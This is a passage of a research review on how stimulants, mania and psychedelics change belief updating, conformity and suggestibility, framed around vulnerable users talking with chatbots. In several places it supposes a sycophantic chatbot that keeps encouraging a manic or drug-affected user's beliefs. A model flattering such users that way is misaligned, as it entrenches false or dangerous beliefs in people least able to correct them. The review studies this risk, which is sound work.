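This effect appeared among participants who felt the emotion the task was meant to produce, and it was weaker in the rest. Selecting people this way undoes part of the benefit of random assignment. People who are easily excited may also respond more favorably to advertisements, in which case the comparison partly measures a trait. The participants also spent no money of their own, and saying you would buy something is much easier than paying for it.

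## Drug trials and patient studies on stimulants and mania

Researchers link both stimulants and mania to dopamine, which helps the brain learn from reward. On the standard account, dopamine neurons fire more when something turns out better than expected and less when it turns out worse, and the brain adjusts its expectations accordingly. Amphetamine and methylphenidate raise dopamine directly. The link with mania is less direct, and rests on findings that stimulants can trigger manic symptoms in some people and that antipsychotic drugs, which block dopamine receptors, reduce them. Since experimenters cannot induce mania, the evidence about it comes mostly from studies of patients.

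### From misplaced significance to a delusion

The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur's 2003 theory of aberrant salience connects dopamine to delusions. Salience is how strongly something grabs attention. According to *Aberrant salience correlates with psychotic dimensions in outpatients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, irrelevant things start to seem important when dopamine neurons fire at the wrong moments. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* gives the example of a newspaper left open at a story about email hacking. A person with mild symptoms might wonder whether it is a sign, while a person with active psychosis might be convinced it is a warning that someone is monitoring their messages.

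At first the person may have only a sense that something is going on. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers called this the delusional atmosphere, and *Aberrant salience relationship with first rank symptoms* describes it as a time of apprehension in which the world seems uncertain and full of new meanings. A belief then forms to explain the feeling. For example, the belief "They are watching me" explains the newspaper, the parked van and the stranger who looked up. The person then notices more events that seem to fit the belief, which can sustain it.

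The process Kapur's theory describes requires only one person. Agreement from a friend or a chatbot is a plausible third step, since a person searching for an explanation will probably value one that a second party endorses, but research on salience does not establish this. By the same reasoning, an ordinary explanation (someone was reading the paper over lunch) should help most early on, before the person has settled on a frightening one.

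*Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia* reviews evidence that people with schizophrenia produce and release more dopamine than other people. However, the aberrant salience theory's place in Bayesian models of belief is unsettled. The theory most naturally corresponds to giving new evidence too much precision, but *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia* associates aberrant salience with overly strong priors.

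### Caffeine and good arguments

The drug trials closest to ordinary persuasion used caffeine. In *Caffeine cognition and persuasion* (2005), participants drank orange juice with or without 3.5 mg of caffeine per kilogram of body weight (about 245 mg, or two to three cups of coffee, for a 70 kg person). They then read a text opposing voluntary euthanasia, which contradicted their existing views. Those given caffeine agreed with the text more, and their views on abortion, which it did not discuss, also shifted more.

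In a second experiment, which varied the quality of the arguments, caffeine made people process them more carefully. *Caffeine, Physiological Arousal, and Mood* (Coney, 2010), an undergraduate thesis that reviews this research, reports that only the strong arguments changed the minds of people on caffeine. Gullible readers would have accepted the weak arguments too. In McGuire's terms, caffeine seems to have improved reception rather than increased yielding.

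Martin, Hamilton and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of caffeine on persuasion and attitude change*, confirmed this by distracting participants with a second task. Caffeine increased attitude change when the distraction was slight, but when it was heavy, the message changed nobody's attitude, with or without caffeine. The attitudes that people formed on caffeine also resisted a later opposing message, as one would expect if they came from careful thought.

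Caffeine may also change whom people listen to. Martin and Martin (2006), in *The effects of caffeine consumption on direct and indirect majority and minority influence*, gave 72 people caffeine or a placebo and told them that either a majority or a minority endorsed a message about euthanasia. In the placebo group, majority endorsement shifted views on euthanasia, while minority endorsement shifted views on the related subject of abortion. In the caffeine group, majority endorsement shifted views on both subjects and minority endorsement shifted neither. Better processing of arguments doesn't obviously explain this, because majority support doesn't make an argument stronger.

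Caffeine withdrawal in the earlier placebo groups may explain the whole effect. Coney gave caffeine or a placebo to 36 students who normally consumed 100 to 500 mg of caffeine a day, then showed them arguments for compulsory final exams at a nearby college. Caffeine did not change their attitudes. Their heart rates fell on caffeine and rose on placebo, which Coney attributes to withdrawal in the placebo group. If the earlier placebo groups were also missing their usual coffee, caffeine may just have restored normal concentration. But Coney divided the students among two drinks and three mood conditions, with only about six students per combination, and could easily have missed a real effect.

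Coney also describes an experiment from the early 1970s in which Mintz and Mills gave people caffeine and told some of them it was a painkiller. Both caffeine groups changed their attitudes more than a placebo group, but the people told it was a painkiller, who did not know why they felt aroused, changed the most. They may have taken their excitement as a sign that the message was compelling. Someone at the start of a manic episode may also not know why their heart is racing, though people who take a stimulant usually do.

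### Methylphenidate and other people's opinions

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *Modulation of social influence by methylphenidate* (2012), researchers gave 38 healthy women a single 20 mg dose or a placebo. Each woman rated how trustworthy 153 faces looked, and after each rating saw the average rating from a group of her peers. About half an hour later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the women to rate all the faces again.

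Both groups moved towards their peers' opinions. After moderate disagreement, the women on methylphenidate moved twice as far as those on placebo, but the drug made no such difference after large disagreement. Its effect therefore looks more like greater attention to a mild social signal than a general readiness to agree. The women rated the faces without seeing the group's opinion again, so they were probably not just complying. But whether a stranger's face looks trustworthy has no correct answer, and adjusting to other people's impressions is hardly a mistake.

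This kind of task has a statistical weakness called regression to the mean. Someone who first rates a face far above the group's average has probably rated it higher than they usually would, so their second rating will tend to fall regardless of what they see in between. *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* added a control group to measure this effect, and found that some real conformity remained after accounting for it. The effect should also be the same in the drug and placebo groups, unless the drug made the first ratings more erratic.

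A study of patients makes it harder to attribute increased conformity to dopamine alone. *Socially Learned Attitude Change is not reduced in Medicated Patients with Schizophrenia* used the same kind of task with 32 patients and 39 controls. The patients conformed at least as much as the controls, and those on higher doses of antipsychotics conformed more. So conformity rose both with methylphenidate, which raises dopamine, and with antipsychotics, which block dopamine receptors. However, the study did not assign doses at random, and sicker patients may have received higher ones. Methylphenidate also raises noradrenaline, which could explain its effect on the women.

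### Levodopa and unwelcome news

People with Parkinson's disease take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, to replace the dopamine they have lost. It is not a stimulant, but it is useful here because it raises dopamine more selectively than stimulants do.

Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012), in *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans*, tested 21 healthy volunteers twice, a week apart, once on 150 mg of levodopa and once on a placebo. In the task, which researchers later used to study people under threat, volunteers estimated their risk of 40 misfortunes, then estimated it again about 15 minutes later.

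On levodopa, people revised their estimates less after bad news (an average risk higher than they had guessed), an effect seen in 76% of the volunteers. Their response to good news did not change. Their memory for the figures was, if anything, slightly better on the drug, so they had not simply forgotten the bad news. In another 19 volunteers, citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, had no effect on how they revised their estimates. Sharot and colleagues suggest that levodopa hides the dip in dopamine that normally follows a disappointment, which weakens the brain's signal to lower expectations.

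Shah and colleagues' criticism of how researchers score this task applies here too, but it matters less than usual because the same people took both the drug and the placebo.

Levodopa did not change the volunteers' mood. *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* (Liggins, Pihl and colleagues, 2012) likewise found that neither 100 mg nor 200 mg made healthy people feel happier. Someone might therefore become harder to warn without feeling elated or noticing any change. But in an earlier experiment reported in *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* (Sharot, Shiner and colleagues, 2009), people who took levodopa while imagining pleasant future events later expected more pleasure from those events.

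This result is the opposite of the one for threat, which made people take in bad news better. A large dose of amphetamine raises dopamine and can also make people tense and afraid, so it is hard to predict how someone will respond after taking one.

### Psychosis and mania in prescription records

None of these trials measured delusions, so the main evidence on them comes from medical records. In *Psychosis with Methylphenidate or Amphetamine in Patients with ADHD*, Moran, Ongur and colleagues (2019) used American insurance claims from people aged 13 to 25 who had started one of the two drugs. They excluded anyone with a recorded history of psychosis or bipolar disorder and paired each patient on methylphenidate with a similar patient on amphetamine. They counted a psychotic episode when a new diagnosis came with an antipsychotic prescription.

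| | Methylphenidate | Amphetamine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 110,923 | 110,923 |
| Psychotic episodes | 106 | 237 |
| Share of patients | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| Episodes per 1,000 person-years on the drug | 1.78 | 2.83 |

The risk was small with either drug, and overall about 1 patient in 660 had an episode. Patients on amphetamine had 1.65 times the rate of those on methylphenidate (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.09), or about one extra episode for every thousand people treated for a year. Moran and colleagues had no untreated group, so they could not tell whether either drug raises the risk.

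*Development of Psychosis and Bipolar Disorder in Individuals with ADHD* cites a worldwide rate of 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 person-years and a 4.74-fold higher risk for people diagnosed with ADHD in childhood. Multiplying the two gives a rough comparison rate of about 1.3 cases per 1,000 person-years, not far below the rate on methylphenidate. But the worldwide rate covers all ages, and these patients were near the age at which psychosis most often begins.

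A later study, also led by Lauren Moran, examined dose and included mania. McLean Hospital's *High Doses of Some Prescription Stimulants Tied to Increased Psychosis Risk* (2024) reports that the researchers compared 1,374 people aged 16 to 35 who had a first episode of psychosis or mania with 2,748 people hospitalised for other psychiatric conditions. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, people who had taken prescription amphetamine in the past month had 2.68 times the odds of psychosis or mania as people who had not. Those taking more than the equivalent of 30 mg of dextroamphetamine a day, or 40 mg of Adderall, had 5.28 times the odds. Methylphenidate was not associated with a significant increase in the odds.

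A study of this design compares people who are ill with people who are not, so it cannot give an absolute risk. If the risk without amphetamine were 1 in 1,000, for instance, odds 5.28 times as high would make it about 1 in 190. McLean Hospital also reports that 81% of cases among people on high doses were attributable to the drug. That percentage is calculated from the odds ratio, since (5.28 − 1) ÷ 5.28 is 0.81, and is correct only if the drug caused the whole difference. But some patients may have received high doses because they were restless or unable to concentrate in the weeks before they became ill.

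Doctors' choices distort such comparisons in other ways. *Risk of Newly Diagnosed Psychotic Symptoms in Youth Receiving Medications* found that the rate of psychotic symptoms was 1.6 times as high during exposure to amphetamines but did not increase with methylphenidate. The rate was 2.0 times as high with atomoxetine, an ADHD drug that is not a stimulant. Doctors sometimes choose atomoxetine for patients they fear might become psychotic, which could account for the increase with that drug.

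Two studies from 2026 tried to deal with this problem. *Methylphenidate Treatment and Risk of Psychotic Disorder* (Healy, O'Hare and colleagues, 2026) relied on the fact that some Finnish hospital districts prescribe more methylphenidate than others for reasons unrelated to the individual patient. It found no significant effect on psychosis among 3,956 young people with ADHD. However, the confidence interval for four years of treatment ran from a fall of 49 percentage points to a rise of 11. Only about 6% of the sample developed psychosis, so the interval is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

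In *Prescription psychostimulants, atomoxetine and the risk of psychosis in adults*, Bach, Franck and colleagues (2026) followed 3,770 Swedish adults who had already had psychosis and then started a stimulant or atomoxetine. The group had 493 hospital admissions for psychosis in the six months before starting treatment and 470 in the six months after (rate ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.08). This is reassuring about a group that many doctors would hesitate to treat. But doctors probably chose patients who seemed stable, about half were also receiving antipsychotics, and only 412 started on an amphetamine. Bach and colleagues also cite a study of 12,856 young people in which the odds of admission for psychosis or mania were 1.86 times as high in the 60 days after starting a stimulant.

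At ordinary doses, methylphenidate has little or no established effect on psychosis, while amphetamine probably carries a small risk that grows with the dose. Most people who take either drug as prescribed never become psychotic. Hospital records can't show whether they become slightly easier to persuade.

### Stimulants at high doses

Misuse is much more dangerous, and experiments have shown directly that amphetamine can cause psychosis. *Amphetamine-induced psychosis* describes early studies in which researchers gave healthy people rising doses of amphetamine until they became psychotic, often after 100 to 300 mg. The symptoms went away within six days, and antipsychotics blocked the effect. Some participants never became psychotic because their heart rate, blood pressure or temperature rose too high and the researchers had to stop.

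Research on methamphetamine, a stronger relative of amphetamine that people mostly take illegally, shows the same relation with dose. *Violent offences of methamphetamine users and dilemmas of forensic psychiatric assessment* reports on a study that followed dependent users over time. The odds of psychotic symptoms were 4.0 times as high in months with 1 to 15 days of use as in months of abstinence, and 11.2 times as high in months with 16 or more days of use. Because the study compared the same people at different times, lasting differences between users and non-users can't explain the result, though changes that accompany a binge, such as several nights without sleep, still could.

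According to *A Comparison of Methamphetamine-Induced Psychosis and Schizophrenia*, a meta-analysis put the prevalence of methamphetamine-induced psychotic disorder at 36.5%, but individual studies range from 7% to 76%. McKetin, Clare and colleagues, in *How does a family history of psychosis influence the risk*, found that a family history of psychosis raised the risk, but that people without that history also had symptoms in weeks when they used the drug. Symptoms usually fade within days of stopping the drug, but *Methamphetamine-induced psychosis* cites estimates that they persist in 5% to 15% of users.

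The difference between treatment and misuse matters when interpreting the chatbot cases that involve stimulants, because a person taking a steady 20 mg of methylphenidate is in a very different state from someone several days into a methamphetamine binge.

### Bipolar disorder between episodes

The most relevant study of belief change in bipolar disorder tested patients while they were well. In *Belief updating in bipolar disorder predicts time of recurrence* (2020), Ossola, Garrett and colleagues gave 45 patients in Parma the misfortune task used in the levodopa trial. They then saw 36 of the patients about every two months for five years, and 30 of those 36 had a new episode in that time.

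Patients who revised their estimates more after good news stayed well for longer than those who revised them less. If selective attention to good news led to mania, they should have become manic sooner. The pattern did not differ detectably between manic and depressive relapses. Ossola and colleagues speculate that taking in too little good news leads to a gloomy outlook, which brings on the poor sleep and irritability that often precede both kinds of episode.

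The sample was small for such a complicated analysis. The main model included a dozen variables for about 35 people, and a fuller one included 23 variables, which makes chance patterns hard to exclude. The researchers checked the fuller model by predicting each patient's time to relapse from the other patients' data, and the predictions correlated moderately with the actual times (r = 0.52). Even if the finding holds up, it concerns vulnerability months before an episode, and the patients' way of using evidence could change completely once they became manic.

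In *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability* (2015), Eran Eldar and Yael Niv had volunteers play slot machines before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw that raised or lowered their mood. To people who described their moods as unstable, the same payouts seemed better after a big win on the wheel than after a big loss. In simulations, a good mood made rewards seem larger, which raised the mood further, until expectations were so high that ordinary results disappointed. The volunteers were not manic, so this remains a model of how mania might develop.

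The evidence on stimulants in people with bipolar disorder is also mixed. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues cite a study in which up to 40% of patients had manic or milder hypomanic symptoms within two months of starting a stimulant, but also a meta-analysis that found no increase over placebo. In a Swedish study, *Reduced risk of cause-specific hospitalisations and all-cause hospitalisation/mortality*, people with bipolar disorder had fewer hospital admissions while taking ADHD drugs. *Safety of Stimulants Across Patient Populations* describes a short trial of methylphenidate in people with acute mania, in which only 1 of 22 participants dropped out because of side effects.

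### Whether mania opens the mind or only one side of it

Very few studies directly examine how people respond to evidence during a manic episode. They may be unable to give valid consent or sit through 40 questions, and hospitals start treating them quickly. In one exception, *Decision-making cognition in mania and depression* (2001), Murphy and colleagues had patients bet on which of two colours hid a token. Manic patients made worse choices than healthy people, and the most severely ill did worst. The task measured how well patients judged plain odds, not how suggestible they were. Direct experiments on whether manic people accept misleading suggestions, or change their minds when corrected, would be far more informative.

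Mania could change beliefs in two quite different ways. It might make people pliable in general, so that they respond more to everything they hear. Or it might make them responsive only to ideas that suit their mood and deaf to the rest. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a man is unsure whether his business plan will succeed. Encouraging replies put the chance at 70%, discouraging ones put it at 30%, and each reply moves him a small part of the way towards its figure. After many replies, his estimate settles at roughly these levels:

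| Listener | Equal numbers of each reply | Three encouraging replies for each discouraging one |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 60% |
| Twice as responsive to both | 50% | 60% |
| Three times as responsive to encouragement | 60% | 66% |

General pliability changes how quickly the man reaches his final estimate, but not what it is. Selective responsiveness changes the estimate itself, and has the same effect as a chatbot that encourages three times as often as it discourages. A selective listener with a sycophantic chatbot ends up furthest from the middle, and is slow to return because he gives each correction little weight.

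The indirect evidence supports selective responsiveness. Levodopa weakened only the response to bad news. In the island game, a week of short nights increased learning from wins but had no clear effect on learning from disappointments, and mania also shortens sleep. Clinical descriptions of mania also fit, because manic people are often irritable when others contradict their plans. Some people with bipolar disorder write instructions in advance about how others should treat them during an episode, partly because they expect to reject advice at the time. The main evidence against a simple version of this view is the Parma result, in which taking in good news was associated with staying well.

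Both descriptions could be true of different beliefs. A manic person's thoughts race, and within an hour they may drop a plan for a restaurant and start planning a film, which makes them seem very easy to persuade. Throughout, they may remain certain that they are exceptionally gifted. A chatbot might then easily change the details of their project without weakening their belief that it will succeed. To test this, researchers would need to give the same people flattering, neutral and unflattering information, some of it false, once during an episode and again after recovery.

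## Experiments and follow-up studies on psychedelics

Psychedelics are easier to study than mania because researchers can give healthy volunteers the drug and a placebo in random order. The classic psychedelics, which include LSD, psilocybin (from magic mushrooms) and the Amazonian brew ayahuasca, act mainly by stimulating the serotonin 2A receptor. Claims about how they affect beliefs often fail to distinguish three periods: the hours of the trip itself, the following days and weeks, and the months or years in which a changed belief may last. Most experiments cover the trip, and most surveys cover lasting changes. Researchers know least about the days and weeks in between, when a user might tell a chatbot about last weekend's trip.

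### The theory that psychedelics relax beliefs

The best-known theory is REBUS, short for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics", which the neuroscientists Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston set out in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (2019). According to the theory, high-level priors, which are broad assumptions about oneself and the world such as "I am worthless", normally suppress feelings, memories and sensations that don't fit them. Psychedelics are thought to lower the precision of these priors, so the suppressed material gains influence and a patient can revise a harmful belief. Carhart-Harris and Friston add that this takes the right preparation, care and aftercare.

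In the case of the man who hopes his invention will make him famous, REBUS describes the weakening of his prior beliefs. By itself, the theory predicts that he would be easier to persuade in general, but not especially drawn to flattering or strange ideas.

Some theorists object that psychedelics can also strengthen beliefs. People on them see faces in random patterns, as if expectations were shaping their perception more than usual, and some become paranoid or feel certain that they have discovered a great truth. Defenders of REBUS can answer that relaxing one belief makes it easier for another to take hold. That may be right, but they still need to specify when psychedelics will relax beliefs and when they will strengthen them.

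REBUS is only one of three prominent models of how psychedelics work, according to the review *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics*. REBUS gives a central role to the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are active when people think about themselves. The two rival models place the main effect in the thalamus, which filters information on its way to the cortex, or in the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells connected to most of the cortex. Neither addresses belief as much as REBUS does.

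### Suggestibility during the trip

In *LSD enhances suggestibility in healthy volunteers* (2015), Carhart-Harris, Kaelen and colleagues injected ten people with 40 to 80 micrograms of LSD on one day and a placebo on another. Near the peak of the drug's effects, the volunteers took the Creative Imagination Scale, a test in which people are asked to imagine, for instance, that an outstretched arm is growing heavy or that they are drinking cool water, and then rate how strongly they felt it. Ratings were higher on LSD than on placebo (p = 0.018), by about 20% according to New Scientist's *LSD’s Ability To Make Minds Malleable Revisited*.

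The scale measures how vividly people respond to a suggestion, which is very different from believing a false claim. New Scientist reports that one volunteer's arm ached under imaginary dictionaries even though the volunteer knew they weren't real. LSD may just have made imagined scenes more vivid. A separate test of mental imagery showed no significant increase (p = 0.11), but ten people are too few to rule one out.

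A larger trial in Brazil had a similar result with a low dose. In *LSD, madness and healing*, Wießner, Falchi and colleagues (2021) gave 24 people 50 micrograms of LSD and a placebo, two weeks apart and in random order. Scores on the same scale were higher on LSD than on placebo (p = 0.002), although the volunteers completed the scale almost five hours after the dose, when the drug felt only about half as strong as at its peak.

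The trial was designed to be double-blind, but Wießner and colleagues acknowledge that it was difficult to hide which days participants received LSD. All of the participants had taken it before, 17 times on average. A volunteer who recognises the drug and expects it to make imagined things feel real may rate them as more real because of that expectation.

The Brazilian volunteers also reported much more aberrant salience on LSD, including seeing hidden meanings and feeling that they were about to understand something important. It rose most in those who felt their sense of self dissolve (r = 0.82). The rise in suggestibility did not correlate with salience or with any other effect of the drug, though with 24 people the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

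### Moving towards people who nearly agree

In the early 1950s the CIA tested LSD as a tool for interrogation and "mind control", but nobody ever showed that it worked. *LSD-induced increases in social adaptation to opinions similar to one's own* (Duerler, Schilbach and colleagues, 2020) reports the modern experiment closest to persuasion. In Zurich, 24 volunteers rated pictures of street art from 0 to 100, saw a computer-generated number that they believed was the average rating of 70 earlier participants, and then rated each picture again. Some of these numbers differed from the volunteer's own rating by 15 to 25 points, and others by more than 65. Each volunteer did this once on a placebo, once on 100 micrograms of LSD, and once on LSD after taking ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor.

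LSD made people shift their opinions further towards the group's when the two were already close, but not when they were far apart. Duerler and colleagues suggest that LSD makes similar opinions feel more like one's own and dulls the fear of rejection that normally pushes people to conform when a group strongly disagrees with them. If they are right, the drug would do little to help an outspoken opponent persuade a user, but it would help a sycophantic chatbot more, because the chatbot's replies stay close to what the user has just written.

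However, noise could produce the same pattern. The study used the weight-of-advice formula from the sleep experiment, which counts movement in either direction. If LSD made people's ratings shift by 5 points at random, that shift would score 0.25 when the group's rating was 20 points away, but only 0.07 when it was 70 points away. The comparison also mixes distance with strength of feeling, since a gap of more than 65 points is possible only if the first rating was below 35 or above 65. Ketanserin blocked LSD's effect on brain activity while people looked at the group's rating, so LSD probably changed how they took in the feedback. In the ratings themselves, however, LSD with ketanserin did not differ significantly from LSD alone.

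A 2022 review, *A neurobiological perspective on social influence*, found only these three studies of psychedelics and suggestibility. Wießner and colleagues also cite two from the 1960s.

### Learning quickly and then getting stuck

In *Effect of lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD) on reinforcement learning in humans*, Kanen, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether people on LSD revise their expectations faster, a prediction closer to REBUS. Nineteen volunteers received 75 micrograms of LSD by injection in one session and a placebo in another. About five hours later, they chose repeatedly among three symbols, which produced a smiling face 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. After 40 choices, the best and worst symbols swapped probabilities without warning.

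The researchers fitted the same kind of model as for the island game. The learning rate for good outcomes was 0.87 on LSD and 0.28 on placebo, so one smiling face would raise a symbol's estimated value from 0.50 to 0.94 on LSD and to 0.64 on placebo. The rate for bad outcomes rose much less, from 0.39 to 0.48, so the balance shifted towards good news, as it did with short sleep.

These figures need some caution because LSD did not change how often people chose the best symbol, or how often they repeated a choice after a win or a loss. The difference appears only in the model's estimates. The figures also depend heavily on the task. The rested players in the island game had a learning rate for rewards of about 0.86, nearly the same as these volunteers had on LSD.

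On LSD, but not on placebo, the people who had learned the first set of odds best clung to them most after the swap, which doesn't fit the idea that LSD simply loosens beliefs. Kanen and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which LSD made it easier for rats to unlearn a rule they had learned before receiving the drug. They infer that LSD may weaken beliefs that someone already held but strengthen those that form while the drug is active. The evidence is thin, because it combines one correlation in 19 people with research on other species, and LSD did not increase clinging on average. If the inference holds for beliefs as well as symbols, people would be less resistant to an idea that a chatbot introduces during a trip, and would find it harder to give up later.

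### False insights

Psychedelics often bring a sudden feeling of having understood something. In *An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics* (2024), McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues explain how that feeling could attach to false ideas. In ordinary life, an "aha" moment is a fairly good sign that an idea is right, because it tends to come when the pieces of a problem fit together. People therefore use the feeling as a shortcut for judging whether ideas are true.

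Researchers can trigger the feeling of insight in the laboratory. In one kind of experiment, people read a claim with a scrambled word in it and have to work out the word. When solving the anagram gives them an "aha" moment, they tend to judge the claim more likely to be true, though the anagram is no evidence for it.

McGovern and colleagues propose that psychedelics make feelings of insight more frequent and more intense, whether or not the ideas involved fit together. The feeling then attaches to whatever idea is present, which might come from a memory, a song or another person. Relaxed priors also remove some of the background knowledge that would normally expose a bad idea.

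This theory combines the two errors that the inventor example treated separately. Suppose the inventor's prior drops to a precision of 1, while the chatbot's message, which puts his chance of fame at 80 out of 100, feels like a revelation and gets a precision of 4. His estimate moves four fifths of the way to 80, from 20 to 68. When his sceptical friend argues for 20 the next day, it falls only to 54. With either error alone, it would have risen to 50 and then fallen to 35 or 44.

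No experiment has yet shown the whole sequence in people on a psychedelic. To test it directly, researchers would present true and false claims during the trip, record which ones produced a feeling of insight, and ask participants weeks later whether they still believed them.

### The days and weeks afterwards

Two trials from 2026 followed people after the drug had worn off. In *Acute and post-acute neurobehavioral responses to lysergic acid diethylamide in healthy subjects*, Calder, Diehl and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people 100 micrograms of LSD and a placebo at least four weeks apart. The day after LSD, they did better on a typing exercise, improving more during the breaks between practice. A week after LSD, they reported less stress and rated themselves higher on some aspects of cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking.

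The typing result came from measured speed, but the flexibility result came from a questionnaire. Every volunteer had correctly identified the LSD, and someone who knows they took it last week, and has read that it opens the mind, may well report a more open mind. Calder and colleagues made the placebo more convincing by leading people to think it might be a low dose of LSD, and 79% believed this, but that could not disguise the full dose. They also used repeated tones and magnetic pulses to try to measure changes in the brain's capacity to rewire itself. Neither procedure worked as intended, even on placebo, so the trial cannot show whether that capacity was greater that week.

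*Human brain changes after first psilocybin use* (Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues, 2026) used a test of performance instead. The 28 volunteers had never taken a psychedelic. All of them took 1 mg of psilocybin, which had no noticeable effect, and a month later took a high dose of 25 mg. In the test, people work out a sorting rule, which then changes so that a feature they had learned to ignore becomes the one that counts. A month after the high dose, the volunteers made fewer errors on the changed rule than they had a month after the low dose (d = 0.6).

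Everyone took the doses in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Lyons and colleagues point out that scores had not improved after the 1 mg dose, which makes practice a less likely explanation. People who quickly notice that a rule has changed are responding well to accurate feedback, which is no reason to think that they would accept a bad argument.

Another of their measures is more worrying given the theory of false insights. The day after the high dose, volunteers scored 1.9 standard deviations higher on a scale of psychological insight than after the low dose, and they were still 1.2 higher a month later. The scale measures how much insight people feel they have gained. Nobody checked whether the insights were correct, and many personal insights cannot be checked.

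Other results on cognitive flexibility are inconsistent. *Psychedelic-Induced Neural Plasticity*, a review, describes a placebo-controlled experiment in which people had better visual memory and verbal fluency about a day after taking 50 micrograms of LSD, but did worse on a card-sorting test of flexibility. *Catalyst for change* (2025) reports mixed findings for psilocybin. The evidence does not yet support the claim in *Psychedelics relax predictive processing in the post-acute period* (2026) that psychedelics "consistently increase cognitive flexibility" in this period.

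*From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)* (Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues, 2025), a very small study, comes closest to measuring beliefs. Eleven people rated their confidence in their own beliefs before, during and four weeks after psilocybin. They became less confident in negative beliefs about themselves after 25 mg but not after 1 mg. This fits REBUS and may help to explain why the drug relieves depression. But the beliefs that weakened were mostly ones people would be glad to lose, and the researchers did not try to persuade anyone of anything.

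Much of the discussion of a vulnerable period after taking psychedelics is based on studies of mice. Young mice that spend time with companions on one kind of bedding come to prefer that bedding, but this effect largely disappears in adulthood. In 2023 a team that included the neuroscientist Gül Dölen reported that a single dose of a psychedelic restored this learning in adult mice, for about two weeks with psilocybin and three with LSD. This is good evidence that the drugs can change learning long after they have left the body.

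The mouse experiments measured a preference for bedding and could not test beliefs or responses to arguments. They do not show whether people have a similar period, how long it would last, or whether it would increase trust in what others say as well as enjoyment of their company. *Cognitive functioning associated with acute and subacute effects of classic psychedelics*, a review of human studies, mentions such animal research on MDMA but found only a few studies of people in the days after taking the drug, and these showed no change in cognition.

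### Beliefs that last

The best evidence on lasting change concerns beliefs about what the world is made of. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann et al., 2021) surveyed people online before and after they took a psychedelic on their own initiative. On average, people moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and towards views such as panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is present throughout nature. These shifts were still present six months later, but a shift towards fatalism was not. Data from a separate clinical trial also showed a move away from physicalism.

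People who were more impressionable to begin with changed their views more, and feeling emotionally in tune with others during the experience seemed to account for part of the change. Both findings suggest that the effect depends on other people as well as on the drug. Timmermann and colleagues also found signs that people became more confident in their new views, which relaxed priors alone would not explain.

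*A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022) surveyed people who said that one psychedelic experience had changed their beliefs. The share who thought plants were conscious rose from 26% before the experience to 61% after it, and the share who thought man-made objects were conscious rose from 3% to 15%. An average of eight years later, the new beliefs had not faded. Belief in free will and in superstitions did not change, so these people had not become willing to believe anything at all. But someone who comes to think that objects can be conscious may be more inclined to believe that a chatbot has a mind, and to care what it appears to think of them.

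The survey recruited only people whose beliefs had changed, so it cannot show how often psychedelics change beliefs. It also relied on participants' memories of what they used to think. *Psychedelics and Consciousness* notes that the size and frequency of such changes in the wider population are unknown, and that a survey of philosophy professors found no association between psychedelic use and views on consciousness. Philosophers may be unusual in having settled those views before taking psychedelics.

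### Ceremonies and therapists

In many rituals, someone tries to shape what people on psychedelics believe. The anthropologist David Dupuis has studied this, partly through fieldwork with people taking ayahuasca in the Peruvian Amazon. In *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission*, Dupuis (2021) argues that visions take much of their content from the surrounding culture, and that the drug then makes the visions feel like knowledge. A ritual leader who talks about spirits does not have to argue that they exist, because the participants then see them.

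A related article, *The socialization of hallucinations*, traces the influence to social interaction as well as existing beliefs. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* says the rituals direct people's attention, teach them how to classify what they perceive, and shape their emotions and expectations. *Right-Wing Psychedelia* argues that the political lessons people take from psychedelics depend on their surroundings and on suggestion, and disputes the common idea that the drugs make people liberal.

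This is the closest human parallel to an AI persuader in the same situation, but it doesn't isolate the drug's effect. Participants have usually chosen to attend, and they share songs, hardships and a respected leader. Religions also win converts with these methods without using a drug. Anticult groups and some European authorities have accused such groups of "mental manipulation", a notion that, according to Dupuis, scientists have widely criticised.

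Therapists have a similar influence. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand who has a vision that her mother, now dead, burned her with a cigarette when she was a baby. The memory feels true, and nobody can check it. If her guides have told her that everything she sees will be the truth, she may come to remember her mother differently because of something that never happened. But if they dismiss the vision, she may lose an insight that matters to her. According to the article, such cases are quite frequent in psychedelic therapy.

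Suggestibility may also be part of how the treatment helps. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* reports a reanalysis of a trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant. In the psilocybin group, each standard deviation of suggestibility before treatment was associated with a further drop of about 3.5 points on a standard depression scale. The escitalopram group showed no such pattern. Patients' expectations of psilocybin did not predict how much it helped them, which is some evidence against the view that its benefits come entirely from expectation. However, the suggestibility measured was a lasting trait, so the result indicates who responds most to the treatment, not whether the drug made them more suggestible.

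### Chatbots during and after a trip

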